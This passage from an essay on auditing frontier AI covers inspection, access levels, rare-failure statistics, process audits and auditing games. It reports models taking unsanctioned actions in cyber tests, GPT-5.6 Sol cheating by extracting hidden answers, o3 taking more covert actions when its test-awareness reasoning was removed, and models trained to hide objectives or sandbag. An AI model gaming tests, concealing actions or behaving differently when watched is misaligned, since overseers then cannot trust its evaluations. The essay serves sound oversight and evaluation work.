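**Governments could send inspectors.** They can compel a company to give inspectors access, and they don't depend on it for fees. Some already test AI models with the companies' cooperation. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. The British institute also documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities.

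The main objection to government inspection is the shortage of experts in government, which is partly why Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. But that objection is about who should do the job. A government inspector would face the same number of components, versions and suppliers as a private auditor, and would need much the same access and skill. Inspection is therefore the closest of the four alternatives to an audit, and complexity makes it hard for the same reasons.

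### The Boeing 737 MAX

An inspector who can't keep up with a complex product may come to rely on its maker. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes, a new version of an old airliner, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The plane's MCAS software could push the nose down without any action by the pilots, and it acted on the reading of a single sensor. In both crashes, a false reading set it off repeatedly.

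The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane, but Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the agency's behalf. This arrangement was legal and long established, and it was convenient because few people outside Boeing understood the plane as well as its engineers did. But Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in development, and the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn had judged an earlier, weaker version. They did not find out about the change until after the first crash.

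Brundage and colleagues treat the crashes as a case of commercial pressure overriding safety concerns and as a warning against excessive self-certification. They conclude that AI auditors should do rigorous technical work of their own instead of relying on a company's attestations, and should study the whole system because analyzing components separately gives weaker evidence. They also conclude that staff who report safety problems need independence and protection from retaliation.

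The FAA's experience suggests that a system's maker shouldn't decide which changes the examiner hears about. It doesn't prove that all reliance on the maker ends badly. Regulators had delegated work to manufacturers for decades, and air travel has a strong safety record. An AI auditor will also have to ask the developer's engineers how the system works and believe some of their answers.

### Right about a part, wrong about the whole

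Independent auditors with plenty of access can still mislead people if they examine one part of a company carefully and readers assume the findings apply to the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

An audit of one system does not necessarily cover a developer's other systems. A frontier developer runs early versions, research models and special versions for particular customers alongside its main product. In 2026, for example, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. If an auditor spent a month attacking Fable 5 and found that its safeguards held, the finding would be true and useful, but it would not cover Mythos 5 or Model 2. If a headline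 then reported that Anthropic had passed an audit, readers could wrongly think that the finding covered those models too.

An audit can miss a change in configuration. An auditor might test a chatbot in March and find no serious problem, and in April the company might let it search the web, loosen a filter or send some users to a cheaper model. The original model may be unchanged, but people are now using a system that nobody audited. A similar error is possible even when nothing changes. The filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms had been off ever since the company introduced them elsewhere, so an audit of the public chatbot in June 2025 could have been accurate about that product but wrong about the contractor platforms. To avoid both errors, an auditor has to confirm that the tested configuration matches every one in use, and keep checking.

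A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts seems safe on its own. In a hacking test, developers want the model to attack so that they can measure how dangerous it could be, which is safe as long as the test is sealed off from the real world. An internet connection is also harmless enough for most software. In one of Anthropic's 2026 incidents, a model in a hacking test had an internet connection. According to Anthropic's account, as quoted in the letter from Rep. Casar's office, the model correctly reasoned that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. An auditor who examined only the model might have classed its behaviour as normal for a hacking test, and one who examined only the network might have seen an ordinary connection.

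An auditor who tests a model without its controls could also be too pessimistic about the product, because a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

A security test of a company's public product can miss weaknesses elsewhere. The company may guard the product with passwords, usage limits and monitoring but protect the model's weights poorly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues say that thieves have already stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Anthropic had a less serious breach in 2026, when a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, which they could use for about two weeks without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Nobody took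 the weights, but a test of the public product could have found nothing wrong while the contractors had this access.

### Choosing what to leave out

Brundage and colleagues propose, as a remedy for these errors, auditing the company as a whole. This addresses the problem but makes the auditor's job much larger. The same features that stop a customer from checking an AI system also stop an auditor from checking all of it.

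The work of an audit grows quickly as a system gains settings. A system with ten settings that can each be on or off has 1,024 possible configurations. If the company runs five versions of the model, there are 5,120. At one day per configuration, an auditor would need 14 years to test them all, and by then the company would have replaced every version many times. Most of those configurations never occur in practice, and many of the rest are probably harmless, but the auditor has to decide which ones to skip without knowing what the tests would have found.

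Even with full access to the records, an auditor has to choose which ones to read. When Anthropic looked back at the period without filters, it had all 133 million exchanges, far more than its staff could read. It used its own model Claude Sonnet 5 to search the contractors' messages for dangerous biology, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety exercises, leaving 62 others. Staff read those 62, plus 30 picked at random from the exercises. The review's reassuring conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether the model flagged the right conversations. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's admission that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

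Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily, and often unintentionally, audit "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". A released model with a well-documented set of tests is much more legible than an internal research tool that three teams have modified. Auditors are less likely to make this mistake if they start with the worst plausible harms and work back to the systems that could cause them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), from the AI governance research institute GovAI, roughly follows this approach. It recommends that outsiders working inside AI companies cover at least three areas that matter for internal use: how the company monitors its AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models' goals match what their developers intended.

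Some random selection would also help, because a company that can't predict what the auditor will examine has a reason to keep everything in order. The auditor needs the right to change the plan when something looks wrong. For instance, an auditor who had asked about the filters on Anthropic's main product should have been free to ask where else the model ran.

The company being audited often decides the scope. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A review like this can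 find gaps in the company's reasoning, but it is unlikely to find a forgotten platform that the report never mentions.

A wider arrangement can also narrow once work begins. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access promised by its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, by early December one of the assessors, Apollo Research, was complaining that OpenAI had limited its work to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

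Even a narrow assessment can be useful, because one part of a model's training may contain an important fault. But readers need to know what the assessors left out and who made that choice. They should draw very different conclusions if the assessors skipped the company's internal models because they judged them less risky than if the company refused to let them examine those models.

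## How a model is audited

To audit a model, the auditor decides what the claim about it means, identifies the exact version to test, gets access to it, chooses and runs the tests, estimates the uncertainty in the results, and writes a report. A mistake at any step can spoil the result.

A company might sell pharmacists a chatbot for checking drug doses and claim that it recommends a dangerous dose in fewer than one answer in 1,000. An outside auditor might then agree to check this claim.

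### The claim and the version

The company's claim includes a number, which helps, but "a dangerous dose" could mean any dose above the maximum on the label, or only one that would probably put the patient in hospital. The auditor and the company need to agree on which meaning applies before testing, because afterwards the company will favour whichever one lets it pass. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building an assessment around the developer's stated safety claims, which the evaluator then tries to confirm or refute.

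The auditor also has to distinguish claims about what a model can do from claims about what it usually does. If a developer claims that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, the auditor has to try hard to get that help, because a half-hearted attempt would fail even with a dangerous model. The claim about drug doses concerns what the model usually does, so the auditor needs questions like the ones pharmacists really ask. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it concentrated on what the model could do. It considered current models' capabilities a more important limit on catastrophic risk than their inclinations.

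To fix the version, the auditor records the model's instructions, filters and tools, and how much reasoning it does before answering. *User awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published by the non-profit lab Transluce in August 2026, shows how fiddly this can be. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude models through Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and fixed the tool's version number and the date it gave the model. But automated runs of the tool gave the model slightly different instructions from a normal session and left out the user's email address, so the researchers had to reconstruct the normal instructions. One line, about the computer's operating system, still varied between runs.

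An auditor may want more than one version of a model. OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a version it called "railfree", apparently with some safeguards removed. Comparing two such versions can show how much of a product's safety comes from the model and how much from the safeguards around it. The auditor also has to check that customers are using the version being tested.

### Levels of access

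*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) is the standard account of what auditors can do with different levels of access to a model. Most of its terms come from software testing, but Casper and colleagues added two of their own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box" access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Test questions, and attacks by trial and error |
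| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks that use this information as a guide |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the model, but not to copy it | Almost everything that white-box access allows |
| White-box | The weights and everything the model computes, and the ability to retrain it | Stronger attacks, study of the model's inner workings, and a search for dormant abilities |
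| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the company's own test results | Checks on the developer's methods, and better-aimed tests |

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would alter the output most, and so look for failures systematically. The auditor can also study activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes an input, for signs of something that its answers don't reveal. Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further, can bring out abilities that its refusals normally hide.

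Outside-the-box access helps auditors find the causes of failures. If the pharmacy chatbot keeps getting children's doses wrong, an auditor with the training data might find almost nothing in it about children. An auditor who has read the company's own test results also knows which weaknesses to look at first.

In January 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading private models had only black-box access and a few documents. Casper and colleagues gave several reasons why this was not enough. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter and can easily miss rare failures. They can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. And a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased.

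*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), published later that year, defended black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides evidence about the actual system, works whatever is inside the model, and makes queries easy to repeat. These are good reasons to include black-box tests in every audit, and they don't conflict with the case for deeper access. The paper also described the results of such tests as guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, which is too strong because some models behave differently when tested.

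By 2026, outside evaluators were getting more than this, though how much depended on the company. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could read the raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but OpenAI's list of what it provided did not include weights or activations. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. In the table's terms, this was black-box access plus the model's written reasoning and some outside-the-box information.

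Evaluators also had little time. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026), no frontier company appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, the minimum in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), written with AVERI, called for evaluators to get raw chains of thought, activations, the ability to fine-tune the model, and versions of it with fewer safeguards. It added that outside evaluators should normally get access equivalent to whatever the developer's own evaluators relied on. This seems sensible, because outsiders with weaker tools than the company's staff can hardly check their work.

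Anthropic and OpenAI again gave outside evaluators more access in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope.

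Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download them and auditors can therefore have white-box access without asking anybody. Auditors may still know little about how the developer trained the model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them and alone on the other three, which were on Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

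### Choosing and running the tests

The auditor of the pharmacy chatbot could take questions from a standard pharmacy exam, but the chatbot may have seen them in training and memorised the answers. Exam questions are also tidier than those from pharmacists, who abbreviate, misspell drug names and leave out the patient's weight. Real questions from the company's logs would be better, if privacy rules allow their use, along with some new ones written by an expert who knows which mistakes are most dangerous.

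Small changes in the wording of a question can have a large effect on a model's answers. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked 17 text-based AI models whether they were human, and the rates at which they disclosed that they were AI ranged from 8% to 92%. The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in the responses, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. If an auditor had asked two models differently worded questions, a difference between their answers might have come mostly from the wording.

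Running the tests can also go wrong, especially when the model can act on its own. METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is roughly how many hours a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

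METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on how it scored attempts that involved cheating. When it counted them as failures, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The ordinary confidence interval greatly understated the uncertainty because it was calculated using only one way of scoring.

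METR did not treat any of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. They may well be right, but they depend partly on figures from the company being evaluated.

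Auditors often use a second AI model to grade the answers because people can't read thousands of transcripts, but the grader can miss failures. If it flags only half of the dangerous doses the chatbot recommends, the true failure rate is about double the measured one. An auditor can estimate this error by having pharmacists grade a random sample of the same answers.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

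A chatbot that occasionally recommends a dangerous dose could easily answer 1,000 questions without doing so, so that result doesn't show that it never does.

Let *p* be the true chance of failure on each question. The chance of no failure in one trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance of none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound, the auditor looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

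(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The true rate may be zero, but the trials are also consistent with up to 3,000 failures per million uses. The company claimed a rate below 0.1%, so the auditor needs 3,000 clean trials to confirm the claim at this level of confidence. If the model gave one dangerous answer, the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7, and the auditor would need roughly 4,700 trials with only that one failure.

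Rarer failures require many more trials. An auditor would need three million trials without a failure to show that it happens less than once in a million uses. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. The trials are not independent if the auditor writes 20 questions and asks each one 50 times. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the question, those 1,000 trials contain little more information than 20 would, and the bound for 20 clean trials is about 14%.

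The assumption that trials resemble real use fails more often, and the failure can be harder to spot. If 5% of pharmacists' questions are about children, and the chatbot gets 4% of those dangerously wrong but makes no other mistakes, its overall failure rate is 0.2%, twice what the company claims. An auditor who asked only about adults would see no failures in 3,000 trials, or even in 300,000. More trials reduce uncertainty due to chance, but they don't correct a badly chosen set of questions. An auditor who has the company's logs can at least compare the test questions with real ones and report results separately for groups such as children.

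Deliberate misuse breaks the assumption because attackers don't choose their inputs at random. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 random attempts, someone who makes 3,000 random attempts has a 95% chance of getting through. A skilled attacker would need fewer. So for claims about resisting attack, auditors learn more from how much effort skilled people needed to break the safeguard than from its failure rate on ordinary questions.

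### Models that behave differently under test

Even with perfectly chosen questions, a test can mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Apollo Research and the research programme MATS studied this using 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that leading models were surprisingly good at identifying the tests.

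A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters to auditors only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. In an experiment with OpenAI, Apollo measured how often the company's o3 model took covert actions, meaning things it hid from the people it was working for. When the researchers removed the parts of its written reasoning that mentioned a possible test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning in other runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test of o3 could therefore have missed almost half of the covert actions. The researchers could discover this only because they could edit the model's reasoning, which black-box access doesn't allow.

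Auditors can read a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this is becoming less reliable because the model may not mention the test. Anthropic used white-box methods on its Mythos Preview model and found internal signs of evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, but the model mentioned a possible test in only 0.8%. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to tell Apollo's testers that it was being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol might be worse at recognising tests, or it might recognise them without mentioning it, and an auditor who can read only its reasoning may be unable to tell which.

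METR took GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating as mildly reassuring, since OpenAI had noticed and reported it and would presumably notice worse behaviour too. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, but it makes a cleaner result from a more capable model hard for auditors to interpret.

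The Transluce study found that a model's behaviour can also depend on who appears to be asking. Zhong and colleagues created 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They gave Claude each identity through an email address and a short note about the user, then set it the same tasks for every user, including estimating how likely it was to solve a hard problem, grading an answer and handling borderline requests. None of these tasks called for different responses to different people.

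On average, the differences were small. Compared with ordinary users, well-known AI people got:

- 1.4 percentage points less confidence from Claude that it would really act as it had just said it would
- 1.5 points less confidence that it could solve hard problems
- grades that were lower by 0.11 points out of 10
- written reasoning in 4 percentage points more of the trials about its own behaviour

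Some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points and the share of trials in which it reasoned rose by 25 points. The researchers tested her identity on 24 models from six model families, and 22 reported lower confidence than with ordinary users. The difference was statistically significant for 16 models. Invented people at the same organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so a model may react to the user's employer as well as their name.

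GLM-4.6, an older Chinese model, referred to the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning when it believed it was talking to Askell. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, although the differences in behaviour remained. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

These results don't show that models deceive auditors. Zhong and colleagues mostly asked models what they would do, and did not test how well the models performed on critical tasks. On average, models refused outright about as often for well-known people in AI as for everyone else. In a small pilot, user identity also had no clear effect on a more objective task, judging whether a transcript showed a model gaming its tests.

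The study still gives auditors a reason to be careful, because people who test models professionally often have recognisable names and employers. A test run under such a name may partly measure how the model treats experts. If auditors use invented names and companies instead, the results may not apply to real and powerful users. A shift of one or two points hardly matters if a model passes by a wide margin, but if failure rates shifted by a similar amount, it could matter a great deal for a claim about one failure in 1,000. An auditor can check for this effect by repeating some of the tests under several identities and comparing the results.

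Another remedy is to make tests more realistic. Auditors increasingly use AI models to invent test scenarios, and Anthropic measured how often an AI judge mistook the resulting transcripts for real ones. In coding scenarios that tempted a model to game its tests, the rate was only 4.6%, and it rose to 32.8% when the AI auditor could use real instructions, tools and code. But a realistic setting did little for scenarios that were implausible to begin with. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), adding real code slightly lowered the average realism score, from 7.82 to 7.40, when the model Grok tested whether a DeepSeek model would comply with harmful requests.

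Auditors could also examine records of real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, recommends something like this in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects in the same article that sampling real conversations can't reveal a new problem before it happens. Both are right, so an auditor with enough access should probably run tests and examine records. Steinhardt also says that the field doesn't really know how to solve the underlying problem.

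### Looking for a planted flaw

The 3/*n* bound works for a failure that the auditor has defined and can recognise, such as a dangerous dose, but not for a flaw that nobody has thought of. To measure how well auditors find such flaws, researchers run auditing games, in which they plant a flaw in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a well-known audit for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025. They trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective called reward hacking, which means getting high scores from the system that grades it in training instead of doing what people want. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. One technique in the experiment was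 to ask the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal information that it withholds as an assistant.

Success by three of the four teams is encouraging, but four teams are too few to establish a success rate, and the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. People also can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first round.

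AI auditors can play this game as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an AI investigator that found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to an early theory. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The most useful tools were white-box tools, which examine the model's inner workings, and a search tool for its training data, which supports what Casper and colleagues had argued. But Anthropic also used this game to develop the investigator, so the results may overstate its ability.

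Two other agents in the same project had easier tasks. One built tests for a behaviour that researchers had described to it, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with models and found seven out of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to read many transcripts to confirm them. AI auditors seem much better at testing for a known problem than at discovering an unknown one.

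*AuditBench* is a larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 kinds of behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only use ordinary chat. This rose to 58% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text.

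That tool was black-box, and the white-box tools did worse overall. They helped with some models, raising the success rate on one type from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they did slightly worse than ordinary chat on the models trained most strongly not to confess. This seems to count against Casper and colleagues, though perhaps less than it first appears, because the investigator often failed to use the evidence it had. When one model had learned to cheat on programming tests, a white-box tool correctly pointed to features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Some of the black-box tools also need controls that an ordinary chatbot user doesn't have. Deeper access helps only if the auditor has good tools and knows how to interpret the results.

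The scoring was also generous. The investigator made ten guesses in each run and succeeded if any one was right. In a real audit, nine wrong accusations for every correct one would be a serious problem. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and newer ones may do better.

Human auditors have struggled with harder auditing games. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors had to decide which of five models were hiding their abilities. They classified only one model correctly, and two when they could also train the models.

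These success rates affect how reassuring a clean audit should be. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden flaw, and auditors find such flaws 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A model that passes would still have about a 4.5% chance of being flawed. On the hardest models in *AuditBench*, the investigator's average success rate across all tools was only 22.2%. At that rate, a model that passes would have about an 8% chance of being flawed, only slightly below the 10% chance before the audit.

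It is also unclear how well planted flaws represent natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think theirs may be easier to find than flaws that develop gradually throughout training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that results can vary greatly with how researchers trained the flawed model, and that nobody knows whether tools that work on planted behaviours also work on natural ones. A developer who cites an auditor's success in such a game should therefore say what kind of flaw the game involved.

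### Writing the report

The auditor's report should give enough detail for someone else to judge the result: the exact claim and model version tested, the level of access, how the auditor chose the tests and graded the answers, and the number of trials. If a scoring decision changes the result a lot, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol, the report should give the results under each option. Casper and colleagues consider information about access and methods necessary for interpreting any audit, since "no problems found" is stronger evidence after a month with a model's weights than after a week of chatting with a product.

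Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to summarise how much confidence an audit deserves. The auditor relies more on what the company provides at the lower levels, and could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. They place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible. They also want findings to expire automatically when a key assumption behind them stops being true, for example when the company changes the model.

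The company may have some control over what the auditor can publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and METR informally understood that the approval was only to protect confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

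METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*. The four companies had no right to approve the report, but each could remove its own private information or withdraw silently before approving the use of that information. A silent withdrawal could hide a bad result, because readers would see only the companies that stayed. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI partly addresses this problem by letting Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

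For the pharmacy chatbot, a useful conclusion might be: "We asked version 4.2, with its normal instructions and filters, 3,000 questions drawn at random from those users asked about adults in October. Two pharmacists found no dangerous dose in the answers. For similar questions, we are 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. We did not test questions about children." This is more informative than "independently audited", and a hospital could use it to decide which of its pharmacists should have the chatbot.

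## How a process is audited

A process audit checks whether a developer's staff followed the company's own rules when they built and released a model, which tests of the finished model can't show. The auditor lists the company's commitments, maps the process and who decides at each point, and identifies the internal controls, which are steps in the process meant to prevent or catch a failure. The auditor then judges whether each control would work if followed, checks whether staff followed it, rates the deviations and writes a report.

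Suppose a developer's safety framework, its written policy on dangerous abilities, requires a safety committee to review each model's hazard tests before the model is released. These tests measure whether the model could help someone do something like build a biological weapon. An outside auditor has to find out whether the company followed this rule throughout 2026.

### From the rule to its controls

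The auditor begins by splitting the rule into parts that could each fail. Somebody has to run the tests, the committee has to review the results, and both have to happen before the release. The company may have made related promises elsewhere, such as in a blog post or a letter to a government, and the auditor adds these to the parts to check. Some of the wording will be vague, and the auditor needs to settle what it means before looking at any evidence, for example whether "ships" includes a trial with ten customers.

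The auditor next maps what happens to a model between training and release. In this company, the testing team runs the hazard tests and writes a summary, the committee meets, a release manager gives permission, and an engineer puts the model on the company's servers. For each step, the auditor notes who does it, what record it leaves and who can overrule it. An organisation chart helps, but a walkthrough is better, because the auditor follows one real release from start to finish with the people who handled it. A walkthrough of the March release might reveal that engineers send urgent updates straight to the servers, which the chart doesn't show.

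The auditor can then look for the controls. The release software might refuse to install any model without an approval number from the committee, which would prevent a breach. Somebody might compare the models on the servers with the committee's approvals once a month, which would catch a breach afterwards. If the company has neither control and relies on people to remember the rule, the auditor has already found a weakness.

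*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a company can turn a broad aim into controls. The aim is that the safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe, stays accurate after release. The controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing the possible threats every quarter and meeting about the safety case after each release. An auditor can answer yes or no on whether each control is in place, which would be much harder for the aim itself. But the two people named as monitors may do very little, so passing every check doesn't prove that the company achieved the aim.

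### Design and operation

A control can fail because it was badly designed or because people didn't carry it out. Auditors check for these problems separately, with tests of design effectiveness for the first and tests of operating effectiveness for the second.

To test the design, the auditor assumes that everyone follows the procedure exactly and asks whether an unreviewed model could still ship. It could if the committee approved a model by name, because engineers could change the model after the meeting and release it under that name. The review might also be worthless if the committee received a two-page summary an hour before the launch, or if the release manager could override a refusal without telling anyone. If a control fails this test, there is little point in checking whether staff followed it.

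To test how the process operates, the auditor looks at what people did. For each release, the auditor might compare the time of the committee's approval with the time when customers first got access. If the committee signed on a Thursday but the model had gone out that Tuesday, the company broke its rule, even though the file contains a signed approval. The auditor would also check that the company released the same version the testers examined, which is easy if both have a digital fingerprint.

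The best-established form of this distinction is in SOC 2 reports, which accountants prepare under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. These reports mostly concern how service companies, such as cloud providers, protect their customers' data. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on the design of the company's controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and describes the accountant's tests and results.

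If SOC 2 covered the hazard-test rule, an accountant could truthfully conclude in a Type 1 report dated 30 June that the release software was set up to block unapproved models, even if an engineer had switched off the block for a week in April. An accountant preparing a Type 2 report on the whole year should find that lapse, as long as they tested the right records.

Homewood and colleagues note that technology companies advertise certifications such as SOC 2 but share the reports only under non-disclosure agreements. A customer who sees only the logo should therefore ask which type of SOC 2 report it refers to and which months the report covers.

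Auditors need time to establish operating effectiveness, because a control that began last week has no record to examine. This is a difficulty for AI companies, which often revise their safety frameworks. A company that replaced its release procedure every few months could get repeated favourable opinions on the design of its controls without ever building a long record of following them.

### The evidence and its weaknesses

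Documents are usually the easiest evidence to obtain, and many contain few technical secrets. For the hazard-test rule, they would include the framework, the committee's minutes and the approval forms. But a form can carry a false date, and minutes may record that the committee "noted" the test results without showing whether anybody read them. Homewood and colleagues warn that a reviewer who sees only high-level material, such as organisation charts and board minutes, may not notice that daily practice has drifted from the policy.

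Logs are harder to alter afterwards because software writes them as events happen. But the company still controls them and can switch them off by accident, as Anthropic did on its contractor platforms. A log may record only that the committee's chair clicked "approve" at 16:02, which the chair could have done without opening the results.

To check that the committee approved every model the company released, an auditor has to start with the models that customers could use and look for an approval for each. An auditor who starts with the committee's 12 approvals and looks for the matching releases will find everything in order, even if the company also released a thirteenth model that the committee never saw. The list of models should come from records kept by people who have no reason to leave one out, such as billing records that the safety team doesn't keep.

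Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. A tester might mention that the committee has never rejected a model, or that everyone knew the launch date before the tests began.

Employees also have reasons to keep quiet. They may fear retaliation, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or own shares that would lose value if a launch slipped. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared the rewards. They recommend whistleblower protection and private interviews that staff can trust to be anonymous. But employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about a breach they never mentioned to their own senior managers.

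The auditor could also sit in on a committee meeting to see whether members question the testers or approve the model with little discussion. However, research cited by Homewood and colleagues found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. That is a good reason to have audits, but it makes one well-run meeting weak evidence about the meetings the auditor did not attend.

The strongest evidence usually comes from repeating a step independently. The auditor could rerun the hazard tests on the released model and compare the scores with those the committee saw, or try to push a harmless dummy model through the release software without an approval number. The results don't depend on anybody's memory or honesty, but getting them requires skill, computing power and more access than many companies like to give. A model's scores can also vary between runs, and a block in January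 doesn't prove that the software would have blocked the dummy in April. The auditor can't rerun the committee's judgement, but could give the same results to other experts and ask whether they would have approved the release.

Giving auditors more access makes their findings more reliable but also creates a security risk, because their notes on a company's weak points would be valuable to a thief. One study found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Homewood and colleagues suggest precautions such as logging which files auditors open and keeping the most sensitive papers in a supervised room.

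### Fifty-nine clean cases

Auditors in other fields often can't check every case. A bank may make 10,000 software changes in a year, each of which needs a manager's approval, so the auditor checks a random sample.

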